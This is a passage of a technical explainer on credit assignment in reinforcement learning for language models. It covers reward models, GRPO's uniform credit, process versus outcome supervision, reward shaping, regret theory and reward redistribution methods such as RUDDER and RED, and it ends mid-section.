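# Credit assignment from whole-response ratings: turning one score into step-level rewards

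## Why does one score for a whole response leave the steps unjudged?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system attempts a task and receives a score, and an algorithm then adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers apply this method to large language models after an earlier stage in which the model learns to predict text. The score usually comes late, and *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists its common forms: a correctness mark for a final answer, a person's preference for one complete response over another, and a pass or fail from a set of software tests. Each of these covers a whole piece of work, which may run to thousands of words or dozens of actions, and does not show which parts earned the score. Researchers call the problem of working that out credit assignment. *Scalable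 agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) illustrates it with the board game Go, where the problem is to identify which moves led to winning the match.

The vocabulary comes from older work on games and robots. A *policy* is a rule that assigns probabilities to the possible next actions in a given situation. For a language model, the policy is the model itself, the situation is the prompt plus everything written so far, and the action is the next token (a word or part of one). A *trajectory* is the full record of one attempt. It can be a whole response or, for an agent that uses tools such as a search engine, all the agent's actions and the results it got back. A *step* is any part of a trajectory that can receive its own score, such as a sentence, a line of reasoning or a tool call. A *trajectory-level rating* is one score or preference for the whole trajectory.

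The theory relies mainly on two further quantities. The *value* of a point in a trajectory is the expected final score if the current model continues from there. When the score is pass or fail, this is the chance of passing. The *advantage* of an action is how much better it is than the model's average action at that point. In a plain text response, the only change at each step is the added token, so a token's advantage equals the value after it minus the value before it. For the last token, the final score replaces the value after it. This equality does not hold when tools return unpredictable results, because luck then also changes the value. Advantage is a natural candidate for a step's *credit*, its share of the outcome, though it is not the only one.

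### From comparisons to a score

A program can check the answer to a sum. For most other work the score comes from a *reward model*, which developers train on people's ratings or preferences to predict how good an output is. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, describes the standard recipe. Labellers ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons. The reward model takes a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and outputs one number, $r(x,y)$. Training fits these numbers to the comparisons with a formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a labeller prefers response $y_w$ to response $y_l$ depends only on the difference between their rewards:

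$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $y_w$ is the response the labeller preferred, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to one between 0 and 1. A reward difference of 1 corresponds to a 73% chance that the labeller prefers the higher-scoring response. The loss is then 0.31 if the labeller did prefer it and 1.31 if they preferred the other one, in which case training pushes the two rewards towards the opposite order. Because the loss depends only on the difference between the rewards, adding 5 to every reward doesn't change it, so the InstructGPT developers had to fix the zero point by hand.

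This loss compares only whole responses. If an answer lost because of its fourth paragraph, the comparison doesn't record that, and the reward model can learn it only if responses with similar paragraphs keep losing. The comparisons are also noisy. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

### From a score to a change in the model

The *policy gradient* is the rule that turns scores into changes. For each token the model wrote, it finds the direction in which the model's parameters would have to move to make that token more probable in that context, and moves them that way in proportion to the token's advantage. A negative advantage reverses the movement. As a formula:

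$$\hat g = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \hat A_t \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

The policy $\pi_\theta$ has parameters $\theta$, $s_t$ is the text so far, $a_t$ is the next token, and $\hat A_t$ is an estimate of that token's advantage. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) use "credit" to mean the multiplier $\hat A_t$, whatever its value.

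The crudest choice for $\hat A_t$ is the final score itself. Subtracting a baseline, such as the average score for that prompt, makes the estimate much less noisy. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026) explain in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* why this adds no bias. The probabilities of all possible next tokens sum to one, so subtracting the same baseline whichever token is sampled doesn't change the gradient on average.

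A better baseline would change as the response unfolds. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which typically uses such a baseline. A second network, the value function, learns to predict the final score from each point in the response, and PPO computes advantages from these predictions. PPO also limits how much one batch of data can change the model. Once a token's probability has shifted by a set fraction, 20% in the paper's example, shifting it further in the same direction does not improve the training objective.

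How the value function is used affects the credit each action gets. A *one-step estimate* takes the change in predicted value across a single action. A *full-return estimate* takes the final score minus the predicted value just before the action. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) places these at the two ends of a scale. One-step estimates have little noise, but any error in the value function biases them. Full-return estimates are noisy but still give the right gradient on average when the value function is poor. The paper treats bias as worse than noise because more data doesn't remove it.

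With language models the value function has proved a nuisance. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives two complaints: the value function is typically another network about as large as the policy, and since the reward model usually scores only the last token, it is hard to train a value function that is accurate at every token. The paper's alternative, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), drops the value function altogether. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt, scores each one, and compares each score $R_i$ with the group:

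$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

Every token of response $i$ then gets the same advantage, $A_i$. This is called *uniform credit*. Mishra and his co-authors state it as a theorem, and the proof is short. All the reward arrives at the end, so the total still to come is the same from every position. The baseline is one number for the whole group, so the difference between that total and the baseline cannot depend on position. According to Yang and colleagues, methods without a value function now dominate practice, so uniform credit is the normal case.

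### One mistake in ten steps

Take four responses to a maths problem, scored 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean is 0.5. Each score lies 0.5 from the mean, so the standard deviation is also 0.5, and the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. (That divides by four when computing the standard deviation. Software that divides by three gets 0.58, and advantages of ±0.87; *OR Else* (2026) lists this convention among the things the estimate depends on.)

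Suppose one of the failed responses has ten steps and only the seventh is wrong. All ten steps get −1, including the six sound steps before the error and the three after it, even if those three follow correctly from the wrong number.

Suppose we knew the true values, meaning the model's chance of solving the problem from each point in the response. Say that chance is 50% at the start, rises by five percentage points with each of the first six steps, and then falls almost to zero with the mistake. The table treats each step as one action and omits GRPO's division by the standard deviation so that the columns share a scale.

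| Step | Value before | Value after | One-step estimate | Full-return estimate | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (sound) | 0.50 | 0.55 | +0.05 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| 6 (sound) | 0.75 | 0.80 | +0.05 | −0.75 | −0.50 |
| 7 (wrong) | 0.80 | 0.05 | −0.75 | −0.80 | −0.50 |
| 8 (follows from 7) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | −0.05 | −0.50 |
| 10 (wrong answer) | 0.05 | 0 | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.50 |

The mistake stands out only in the one-step column. That column's ten entries add up to −0.50, the final score minus the starting value, so they divide the outcome among the steps. The full-return column doesn't penalize the steps after the mistake, but it still penalizes the good steps before it, and it penalizes step six more than step one because the expected score was higher by then. The GRPO column has the same number at every step. Even with a perfect value function, whether an algorithm isolates the mistake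 depends on which estimate it computes from that function.

The opposite error occurs in successful responses, where a pointless or mistaken step that did no harm gets +1 with the rest. Both errors also occur when training agents. *TACO* (2026), a paper on training models to use tools, points out that uniform credit reinforces a tool call whenever the trajectory ends well, whether or not the call contributed, and penalises a correct early call whenever a later one spoils the answer.

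### What averaging can repair, and at what price

None of this makes uniform credit wrong on average. Suppose half of a model's attempts at a problem open with a sound set-up, and that 70% of those succeed, against 30% of the others. The average score is 0.5. An attempt with the sound set-up gets +0.5 seven times in ten and −0.5 three times in ten, which averages +0.2, and that is exactly the set-up's advantage. The unfair penalties are real, but larger and equally unearned rewards outweigh them. An identical sentence rarely turns up in two responses, of course. What recurs is the kind of step, and since the same parameters produce all the instances, the pushes on similar steps in similar contexts accumulate. (The exact guarantee belongs to the plain policy gradient. Clipping and the division by the standard deviation both depart from it.)

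This takes many attempts. Scores for attempts with the sound set-up have a standard deviation of about 0.46, so it takes about 21 of them for the average to be two standard errors from zero. If the set-up raised success only from 48% to 52%, its advantage would be 0.02 and the same test would take about 2,500 attempts. The number needed grows with the inverse square of the advantage. In a long trajectory, most steps probably shift the outcome only slightly, while the noise from everything else remains. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues say the variance of the gradient estimate gets worse with length because the effect of one action mixes with the effects of the actions before and after it. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (2023) isolates the effect of length in a simplified setting with independent timesteps, where lengthening the horizon changes only the amount of noise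 in the advantage estimates.

Trajectories have become very long. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, gives a length of about 500 tokens for the solution to a grade-school maths problem and 10,000 to more than 30,000 for hard competition mathematics. DeepSeek's R1 model averaged about 23,000 tokens on the 2025 AIME, an American competition exam. Agents typically take 10 to more than 100 turns and use 100,000 to 500,000 tokens or more. In one set-up on SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, they averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens.

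A longer attempt therefore gives weaker evidence about any one step and also takes more compute to produce. DeepSeekMath sampled 64 responses per question with a limit of 1,024 tokens each, or at most about 65,000 tokens per question. Sixty-four attempts at one of those software tasks would take more than 8 million tokens.

If every response in a group fails, or every one succeeds, each score equals the mean, so all the advantages are zero and the group produces no update. If a model completes a task 5% of the time, every attempt in a group of four will fail about 81% of the time.

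Zhang calls uniform credit a crude approximation that works for shorter trajectories, which seems fair given how much progress in mathematical reasoning came from it. Finer credit may not train better models in practice, because a poor estimate of a step's worth can easily do more harm than giving every step the same credit.

### Why people rate the whole

The main obstacle to having people judge each step is the labour involved. Leike and colleagues base their approach on the assumption that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. A person can tell that a program works without knowing how to write it. Judging each action requires something much closer to the skill of doing the task, and there are too many actions for this to be practical. On their account, letting users judge only outcomes shifts credit assignment from the user to the agent. It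 also leaves room for solutions like Move 37, a move by the Go program AlphaGo that no human would have recommended and that a rater judging each move would probably have marked down.

Projects that collected step labels show how expensive they are. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, used only one dataset of grade-school problems because recruiting annotators who could judge the reasoning accurately had a large up-front cost. They asked annotators to mark only the first major mistake in each solution. After discarding about a fifth of the data for quality, they had 1,560 annotated solutions, which gave 9,856 step labels. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, collected about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions at OpenAI, or nearly eleven per solution. Their labellers first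 had to pass a 30-question screening test. A program could check the final answers to the same problems without human judgement.

That comparison overstates the advantage of outcome rating, though. Lightman and colleagues note that without an easily checked answer, deciding whether a solution is correct amounts to finding its first mistake. A conscientious rater of a legal analysis or a research report has to read the steps anyway. If the rater then records only "worse than the other one", they have done the hardest part of the judging without recording its most useful result, the location of the fault. For work of that kind, coarse ratings seem to reflect habit in how ratings are collected more than any real reduction in effort.

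### Outcome and process supervision

*Outcome supervision* gives feedback on the final result, while *process supervision* gives feedback on each step. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) formalizes this as the learner observing the reward at every step under process supervision, but only the total for the whole trajectory under outcome supervision. Preferences between whole trajectories count as an extension of outcome supervision.

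The corresponding models are the *outcome reward model*, which learns to judge the finished trajectory or its final answer, and the *process reward model*, which scores each step. They are easy to confuse because an outcome reward model can also output a number at every step, but their training labels differ. In Uesato and colleagues' setup, the outcome model's label at each step records whether the solution eventually reached the right answer, while the process model's label records whether the steps so far are correct. For the ten-step response above, all ten outcome labels are "incorrect", while the process labels are "correct" for the first six steps and "incorrect" from the seventh on.

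Partway through a solution, a well-trained outcome model estimates the chance of finishing with the right answer, which is the value, while a process model estimates the chance that every step so far is correct. These estimates differ when a correct step leads to algebra that the model writing the solution usually gets wrong, or when that model tends to notice and fix a certain kind of mistake. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* points out that, despite its name, a process reward model can be trained without step-level labels.

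Step scores alone do not assign blame correctly either. *DeepSeekMath* includes a version of GRPO with process supervision, in which a process reward model scores every step. Each token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores from its own step onwards, so the low score for step seven of the failed response still counts against tokens in step one, though not against those in step eight.

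## Can the worth of each step be recovered from whole-response scores?

The ten-step example assumed we knew the model's true chances of success. In training, usually only the final scores are available, and one score is almost no help in working out what each step contributed. If a response with two steps scores 5, the steps may have contributed 2 and 3, or 5 and 0, or 10 and −5. With ten steps, nine of the contributions could take any value, and the tenth could still bring the total to 5. Asking a hundred people to rate the same response would make the 5 more reliable, but it would not narrow down how much of it came from each step.

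Other responses can. Suppose each step is either good or bad, and four responses cover the combinations:

| Step 1 | Step 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| bad | bad | 0 |
| good | bad | 2 |
| bad | good | 3 |
| good | good | 5 |

Making step 1 good adds 2 to the score whether or not step 2 is good, and making step 2 good adds 3 whether or not step 1 is good, so the credits are 2 and 3. If scores are *additive*, meaning that each step contributes a fixed amount whatever the other steps are like, any three of the four scores are enough to calculate these credits. The fourth can then be used to check whether the scores are additive.

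Whole-response scores can separate the credit for two steps only if some responses get one step right and the other wrong. If a model always gets both right or both wrong, the only scores are 0 and 5, and any two credits that add up to 5 fit them perfectly, however many responses there are. This is probably common, because a model that understands a question tends to both set it up and solve it correctly. A statistics program with the usual small penalty on large coefficients would still give each step about 2.5, but that even split comes from the penalty, not the data.

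### When scores don't add up

Now change the scoring, so that a response gets 1 if both steps are good and 0 otherwise. This is closer to how a maths answer or a software test works, where one error can spoil everything. The additive formula is

$$\text{predicted score} = c + w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2,$$

where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 1 for a good step and 0 for a bad one. If the four combinations are equally common, the best fit by least squares has $w_1 = w_2 = 0.5$ and $c = -0.25$.

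| Step 1 | Step 2 | Score | Predicted | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bad | bad | 0 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| good | bad | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| bad | good | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| good | good | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The formula misses every case by 0.25. More data won't shrink these errors, because noise didn't cause them. The credits also change with the mix of responses, which would affect only the precision of the estimates if scores were really additive. If each step is good 90% of the time, independently of the other, the best fit gives each step a credit of 0.9, with an intercept of −0.81. Each step gets more credit only because the other step is now good more often.

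Adding a term for "both steps good" gives a perfect fit, with a weight of 1 on that term and 0 on everything else. But this assigns the full point of score to the pair and leaves open how to divide it between the two steps. The number of combinations also grows quickly with the number of steps. Ten steps have 45 pairs and 1,024 patterns of good and bad.

### Several quantities called credit

Researchers use "credit" for at least five kinds of quantity, and their values differ even in this small case. The table shows them for the successful response under this both-or-nothing score, assuming the model gets each step right half the time. It also includes the weights from the additive fit for comparison.

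| Quantity | How to compute it here | Step 1 | Step 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | What the step was paid, with the score arriving at the end | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Additive fit | Least-squares weights, leaving out the intercept | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Value change | Expected score after the step minus expected score before it | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Advantage | Expected score given this step minus the average over the model's possible steps | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
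| Shapley share | Average gain over both orders of turning two bad steps good | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Causal contrast, rest held fixed | Swap the step for a bad one and keep the other | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Causal contrast, rest regenerated | Swap the step for a bad one and let the model continue | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |

The value is 0.25 at the start, 0.5 after a good first step and 1 after two good steps. Step 2 gets more credit than step 1 because it settles the outcome, even though it was no harder and no more necessary. Value changes also depend on how good the model is. If the model got step 2 right 90% of the time, the changes would be 0.45 and 0.10, and step 1 would get most of the credit.

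The *Shapley share*, from cooperative game theory, averages how much a step adds to the score over every order in which the steps could turn good. Here, whichever step turns good last adds the whole point, so each step averages 0.5 over the two possible orders. The shares also depend on the baseline, and are 0.375 each when the comparison is with the model's typical steps instead of two bad ones. An exact calculation for $n$ steps needs up to $2^n$ combinations, so methods that apply the idea to language models approximate it.

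A *causal contrast* compares the outcome with what would have happened under a different action. The response would have failed if either step had been missing, so each step gets full credit when the other is held fixed, and the credits add up to 2. Someone debugging the response would want to know that both steps were necessary, though these credits would be a strange way to divide a score. Advantage is also a causal contrast, with the alternative action drawn from the model's own choices. *Direct Advantage Estimation* (2021) interprets advantage as the causal effect of an action on the expected return.

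Value change and advantage are equal in the table, but they can differ because of luck. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of finishing a task and runs a well-chosen search that raises the chance to 70% on average. This time the results are poor, and the chance drops to 40%. The search has an advantage of +0.2, bad luck accounts for −0.3, and the value change is −0.1. An algorithm that used the value change as credit would penalize a good decision. *Skill or Luck?* (Pan and Schölkopf, 2024) splits the whole return of a trajectory in this way, into a part caused by the agent's actions and a part outside its control.

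A step's association with success is a poor guide to its worth. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) includes a 100-step test in which the first action chooses between two branches. On the skill branch, the last action decides whether the reward is 1 or 0. On the luck branch, a coin flip at step 2 decides the reward, and the later actions have no effect, even though half of the trajectories that contain them succeed. The paper's Shapley-based method correctly gave the last action on the luck branch zero credit. Hindsight credit assignment, an older method that reweights past actions based on the outcome, failed because both branches end in the same observation.

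The advantage is the relevant quantity for training with a policy gradient, and it is also the one that whole-response scores can, in principle, determine.

### Potential-based shaping

Designers of reward functions met this ambiguity when they added step rewards to speed up learning and found that careless additions changed what the system learned to do. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm trained a simulated bicycle with a reward for driving towards a goal and no penalty for driving away from it. The bicycle circled the starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres. Klassen (2016), in slides for a University of Toronto course, gives a small example of the same fault. Every move subtracts 1 from the reward, and moving in the right direction adds a bonus of 3. Going forward then gains 2 and going back loses 1, so the agent can gain 1 from each loop forever.

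The standard remedy comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. The designer assigns every situation $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its *potential*, and adds to each step's reward the difference between the potentials after and before it:

$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $a$ is the action, $s'$ is the situation it leads to, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 1$ (no discounting), the additions over a trajectory of $T$ steps cancel in the middle:

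$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \big[\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

By convention the potential is zero once the task is over, so the additions total $-\Phi(s_0)$. This total is the same for every response to a given prompt, so the ranking of responses and the best policy don't change. In Klassen's example, a move forward now earns an extra 3 and a move back loses an extra 3, so a loop loses 2 overall instead of gaining reward.

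A similar cancellation happens at each decision. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the expected total reward from taking action $a$ in situation $s$. Shaping changes it to $Q(s,a) - \Phi(s)$, which subtracts the same amount from the value of every action in that situation, so every advantage is unchanged under any policy. Conversely, Ng and colleagues proved that any other change to the rewards, apart from rescaling them, may make a worse policy optimal unless one knows more about the environment.

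Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several learning algorithms, the added rewards have the same effect as starting the learner with estimates of $Q$ that already include the potential. On this reading, shaping changes the learner's starting point but adds no information about the goal. The value function itself is a natural choice of potential. In the both-or-nothing example, setting $\Phi$ to 0.25 at the start and 0.5 after a good first step changes the rewards from 0 and 1 to 0.25 and 0.5, which are the value changes in the table above. So giving the whole score at the end defines the same task as rewarding each step by its value change.

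Shaping also shows that the credits of 2 and 3 in the additive example relied on an unstated restriction, that the reward for step 2 could not depend on step 1. Without it, other splits fit all four responses. For instance, a good first step could earn 3, followed by 2 for a good second step or −1 for a bad one. A bad first step would still earn 0, followed by 3 or 0 as before. The totals are still 0, 2, 3 and 5. This split is the original reward shaped by a potential of 1 on the situation after a good first step, and any other number would work equally well.

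Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, proved that exact scores for every possible trajectory leave only two things undetermined: shaping with a potential of zero at the start, and rewards for transitions that can never occur. Pairwise comparisons that follow the Bradley–Terry formula also leave a constant in the starting potential undetermined, which is the free zero point that the InstructGPT developers had to fix by hand. The result assumes unlimited data and raters who err in the way the formula describes. Raters who never erred would reveal less, because the frequency of mistakes indicates how far apart two trajectories are in score. Comparisons between fragments of any length, including single steps, would remove the ambiguity altogether.

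Under both splits of the additive example, a good second step beats a bad one by 3, and a good first step raises the expected total by 2. So whole-response scores determine the advantages, given enough varied trajectories. The difficulty is the number of trajectories required.

### How many trajectories it takes

Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, studied this under the additive assumption. There are $S$ possible situations, $A$ possible actions and $H$ steps in each attempt. Every pair of a situation and an action has a fixed average reward, which is the same whenever the pair occurs. After each attempt the learner sees which pairs it went through and the sum of their noisy rewards, so each attempt supplies one linear equation: the number of times each pair occurred, multiplied by its unknown reward and added up, roughly equals the score.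 Regularised least squares then estimates all the rewards together:

$$\hat r = (D^\top D + \lambda I)^{-1} D^\top G$$

Each row of $D$ holds the counts for one attempt, $G$ lists the scores, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\lambda$ sets a small penalty that gives the equations a single solution even when the data alone don't determine one. If we count only good steps and leave out the penalty, the equations for the four responses at the start of this section reduce to $2a + b = 7$ and $a + 2b = 8$, so $a = 2$ and $b = 3$.

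The learner must also try actions whose rewards it doesn't yet know well. One algorithm in the paper plans with optimistic estimates, which is computationally hard. Another adds random noise to the estimated rewards and treats the result as true when planning, which is tractable but has a weaker guarantee. The guarantees bound *regret*, the total by which the learner's expected scores fall short of the best policy's over $K$ attempts. When the learner knows how actions lead from one situation to the next, the optimistic algorithm's regret grows as $SAH\sqrt{K}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. The average shortfall per attempt therefore falls as $1/\sqrt{K}$, so halving it takes four times as many attempts. Efroni and colleagues put the best possible regret with a reward at every step at about $H\sqrt{SAK}$. By that comparison, seeing only total scores multiplies regret by about $\sqrt{SA}$,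 a factor that does not grow with the length of the attempt.

*Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (Du, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) improved this bound by a factor of $\sqrt{H}$. It also tested whether more scores per attempt would help, by dividing each attempt into $m$ equal segments and giving the learner the sum for each. More segments hardly helped, because the learner only needs to predict totals accurately, and the benefit of having more observations is cancelled by each one covering less of the attempt. Totals can suffice even when an adversary changes the losses (negative rewards) from one attempt to the next. For that setting, *Near-optimal Regret Using Policy Optimization in Online MDPs with Aggregate Bandit Feedback* (Lancewicki and Mansour, 2025) achieved a regret of $H^3S\sqrt{AK}$, which matches the best known bound for the same family of algorithms with feedback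 at every step. *Adapting to Stochastic and Adversarial Losses in Episodic MDPs* (Ito, Jamieson and colleagues, 2025) introduced algorithms that handle adversarial losses and have only logarithmic regret when the losses are random.

A thumbs up or down is much less informative than a sum. Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2021), in *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback*, analysed a learner that gets one such label per attempt. They assumed a logistic model,

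$$P(\text{success} \mid \tau) = \sigma\big(w \cdot \phi(\tau)\big),$$

where $\phi(\tau)$ is a known list of $d$ features of the trajectory $\tau$, of length at most 1, and $w$ is an unknown list of weights whose length is at most a known bound $B$. The steps need not have rewards of their own. Regret still grows only as the square root of the number of attempts $N$, but finding the policy that the algorithm calls for may be computationally infeasible. An efficient version has regret of order $N^{2/3}$. It requires that the features add up over the steps and that some policy can reach every direction in feature space.

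Because $\sigma$ is nonlinear, a step's worth depends on the rest of the attempt even when the features are additive. Adding 1 to a running total of 0 raises the chance of success from 50% to 73%, while adding 1 to a total of 5 raises it from 99.3% to 99.8%. The best action can therefore depend on everything that came before, just as a team that is far behind should take risks that a leading team should avoid. This complicates planning more for a robot than for a language model, which already conditions on all the text so far.

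The flat ends of the curve are costly for learning. With one binary label per segment, the regret bound of Du and colleagues contains the factor

$$\exp\left(\frac{H r_{\max}}{2m}\right),$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward for one step, and they proved that an exponential factor of this kind is unavoidable. If totals can be very large, nearly every good or mediocre attempt gets a thumbs up, and the labels hardly distinguish them. In their simulations, with 100 steps and a maximum reward of 0.5, the factor is about 70 billion for one label per attempt and 3.5 for twenty labels. Measured regret grew explosively as the number of labels fell from twenty to one. A pass/fail mark on a maths answer needn't come from a saturated curve of this sort, so the figures don't carry over directly. Still, they suggest that splitting a response into parts helps most where ratings are coarse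 and nearly everything gets the same one.

The learner also needs a record of its steps. *Learning Markov Decision Processes under Fully Bandit Feedback* (Zhuo, Gupta and Nagarajan, 2026) proves that if the learner sees only the total reward for each attempt, regret must grow exponentially with the length of the attempt.

| Work | Feedback | Main assumption | Regret, ignoring logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
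| Efroni and colleagues | Steps and their total | Additive rewards, known transitions | $SAH\sqrt{K}$ |
| Efroni and colleagues | Steps and their total | Additive rewards, unknown transitions, $SA \ge H$ | $S^2A^{3/2}H^{3/2}\sqrt{K}$ |
| Du and colleagues | Steps and segment totals | Additive rewards, known transitions | $SA\sqrt{HK}$ for any $m$ |
| Chatterji and colleagues | Steps and one binary label | Logistic model | Order $\sqrt{N}$, or $N^{2/3}$ if efficient |
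| Zhuo and colleagues | Total only | Steps hidden from the learner | Order $\sqrt{K}$, but exponential in $H$ |

The additive bounds don't carry over directly to language models, because they depend on the same situations recurring, and for a language model the situation is the whole text so far. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{50}$ different openings of ten tokens, and with $S$ that large the bounds give no useful guarantee. Describing steps by shared features avoids this problem. *Near-Optimal Regret in Linear MDPs with Aggregate Bandit Feedback* (Cassel et al., 2024) does this for whole-trajectory totals, and *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (Liu, Wang et al., 2026) extends it to segments. With $d$ features and known transitions, the second paper's regret for sums is $d\sqrt{HK}$, and the contrast between sums and binary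 labels remains. When the algorithm can also choose where to cut each trajectory, the paper's bound is best for equal segments.

These results assume that the true reward is linear in features given in advance. A reward model has to learn its features, with no guarantee that the true reward is linear in them. The theory also relies on deliberate exploration, which common language-model training largely lacks. Efroni and colleagues warn that a plain policy gradient on the total score, the approach closest to current practice, can need a number of attempts exponential in $H$ when good behaviour is hard to find by chance.

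### When the log leaves something out

So far the record of each attempt has contained everything that mattered. For agents it often doesn't. Zhang's survey sets out what one can then infer, starting from a general definition of a causal contrast:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\big[R(a) - R(a') \mid \text{same state before the step}\big]$$

$R(a)$ is the final score after the action taken, and $R(a')$ is the final score after an alternative drawn from a stated reference distribution. After that action, both attempts continue with the same model, time limit, scoring method and treatment of randomness. Changing any of these changes the quantity, as in the two contrast rows of the earlier table.

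Zhang's first proposition is that restoring the exact state before the step identifies this contrast. Running both actions repeatedly from that state and averaging the difference in scores gives an unbiased estimate of $\Delta$. Most of the difficulty is in restoring the state exactly. An agent's state includes files, web pages and running programs as well as the transcript, and copying the transcript into a fresh session restores only the transcript.

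His second proposition is that without such restoration, one may not be able to tell from text logs even whether a step helped or hurt. He proves this with a small example. A hidden condition is on or off with equal probability, and the log doesn't show it. The agent takes action 1 when it is on and action 0 when it is off, perhaps because it saw a screenshot that the log omits. Every attempt succeeds. The last two columns show two possible worlds that differ only in what would have happened if the agent had acted otherwise.

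| Hidden condition | Action taken | Recorded score | Score of the other action, world A | Score of the other action, world B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| off | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In world A, action 1 scores 1 point higher than action 0 when the condition is on and the same when it is off, so its average effect is +0.5. In world B, the two actions score the same when the condition is on, and action 1 scores 1 point lower when it is off, so its average effect is −0.5. Both worlds produce identical logs, so no method can determine from the logs which world it is in, however many logs it has.

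Suppose, as a milder case, that half of an agent's tasks are hard and the log doesn't show which. Consulting the documentation raises the agent's success rate from 20% to 40% on hard tasks and from 80% to 90% on easy ones, and the agent does so on 90% of hard tasks and 10% of easy ones. Attempts with a consultation then succeed 45% of the time, against 74% for the rest. A reward model trained on these logs could easily learn to penalize consulting the documentation, even though it helps on both kinds of task.

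Logs can support a causal conclusion if they meet two further requirements. Among attempts that look the same in the log, the choice of action must be unrelated to anything hidden that affects the outcome, and both actions must occur. Recording the difficulty would be enough in the documentation example, but recording the condition would not be enough in the example with two worlds, because the agent never takes action 0 when the condition is on. Zhang's survey audited the full texts of 42 methods and found that ten had a mechanism that explicitly addressed missing information of this kind. The survey classes step scores from reward models and AI judges as predictions or proxies, unless someone has checked them against actual interventions or continuations.

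## How can an existing reward model's score be divided among the steps?

A team that trains on human preferences already has a reward model, and running it again costs far less than paying people to judge steps. Several methods therefore try to get step rewards from that model. Most use *reward redistribution*, which divides a final score into step rewards that add up to it. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) introduced the idea and applied it to games.

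### RUDDER

RUDDER trains a second network on completed games. The network is an LSTM, which reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a memory of what it has read. At every time step it predicts the game's final score from the events so far. If $g_t$ is the prediction after step $t$, the reward for that step is the change in the prediction:

$$r_t = g_t - g_{t-1}$$

If picking up a key raises the predicted score from 10 to 60, the agent gets 50 points immediately, even if the game gives no points until the agent opens a door hundreds of moves later. If the last prediction differs from the actual score, a correction at the end adds the difference, so the rewards still sum to the actual score.

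With perfect predictions, future rewards average zero at every point, because each prediction already accounts for any change that could be foreseen. An algorithm can then judge an action by its immediate reward alone. Arjona-Medina and colleagues proved that the expected reward under this ideal division equals the change in expected final score from one action to the next, and that the advantages are the same as in the original task.

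Imperfect predictions leave the best policy unchanged but can slow learning. If the prediction changes when nothing important has happened, the agent receives a spurious reward. RUDDER uses an LSTM partly to reduce this problem. An LSTM's consecutive predictions draw on the same memory, so their errors tend to be similar and to cancel when one prediction is subtracted from the next. A network that predicts from each situation separately produces more spurious rewards.

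RUDDER learned faster than PPO on 32 of 52 Atari games and finished with higher scores on 29. The overall margin was modest, and the gains were clearest in games with long-delayed rewards, such as Bowling. According to the paper, the extra network may not be worth training when rewards arrive promptly, and LSTMs have trouble with very long sequences.

### RED

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, kept the subtraction and dropped the extra training. RED takes a reward model $R$ that someone has already trained on whole responses and applies it to every prefix of the response $y$ to prompt $x$. A token's reward is the change in score when that token arrives:

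$$\tilde r_t = R(x, y_{\le t}) - R(x, y_{\le t-1})$$

Subtracting the scores at the ends of sentences gives sentence rewards in the same way. Here is an invented reply to a customer who asks for a refund, with a score of 0 for the prompt alone:

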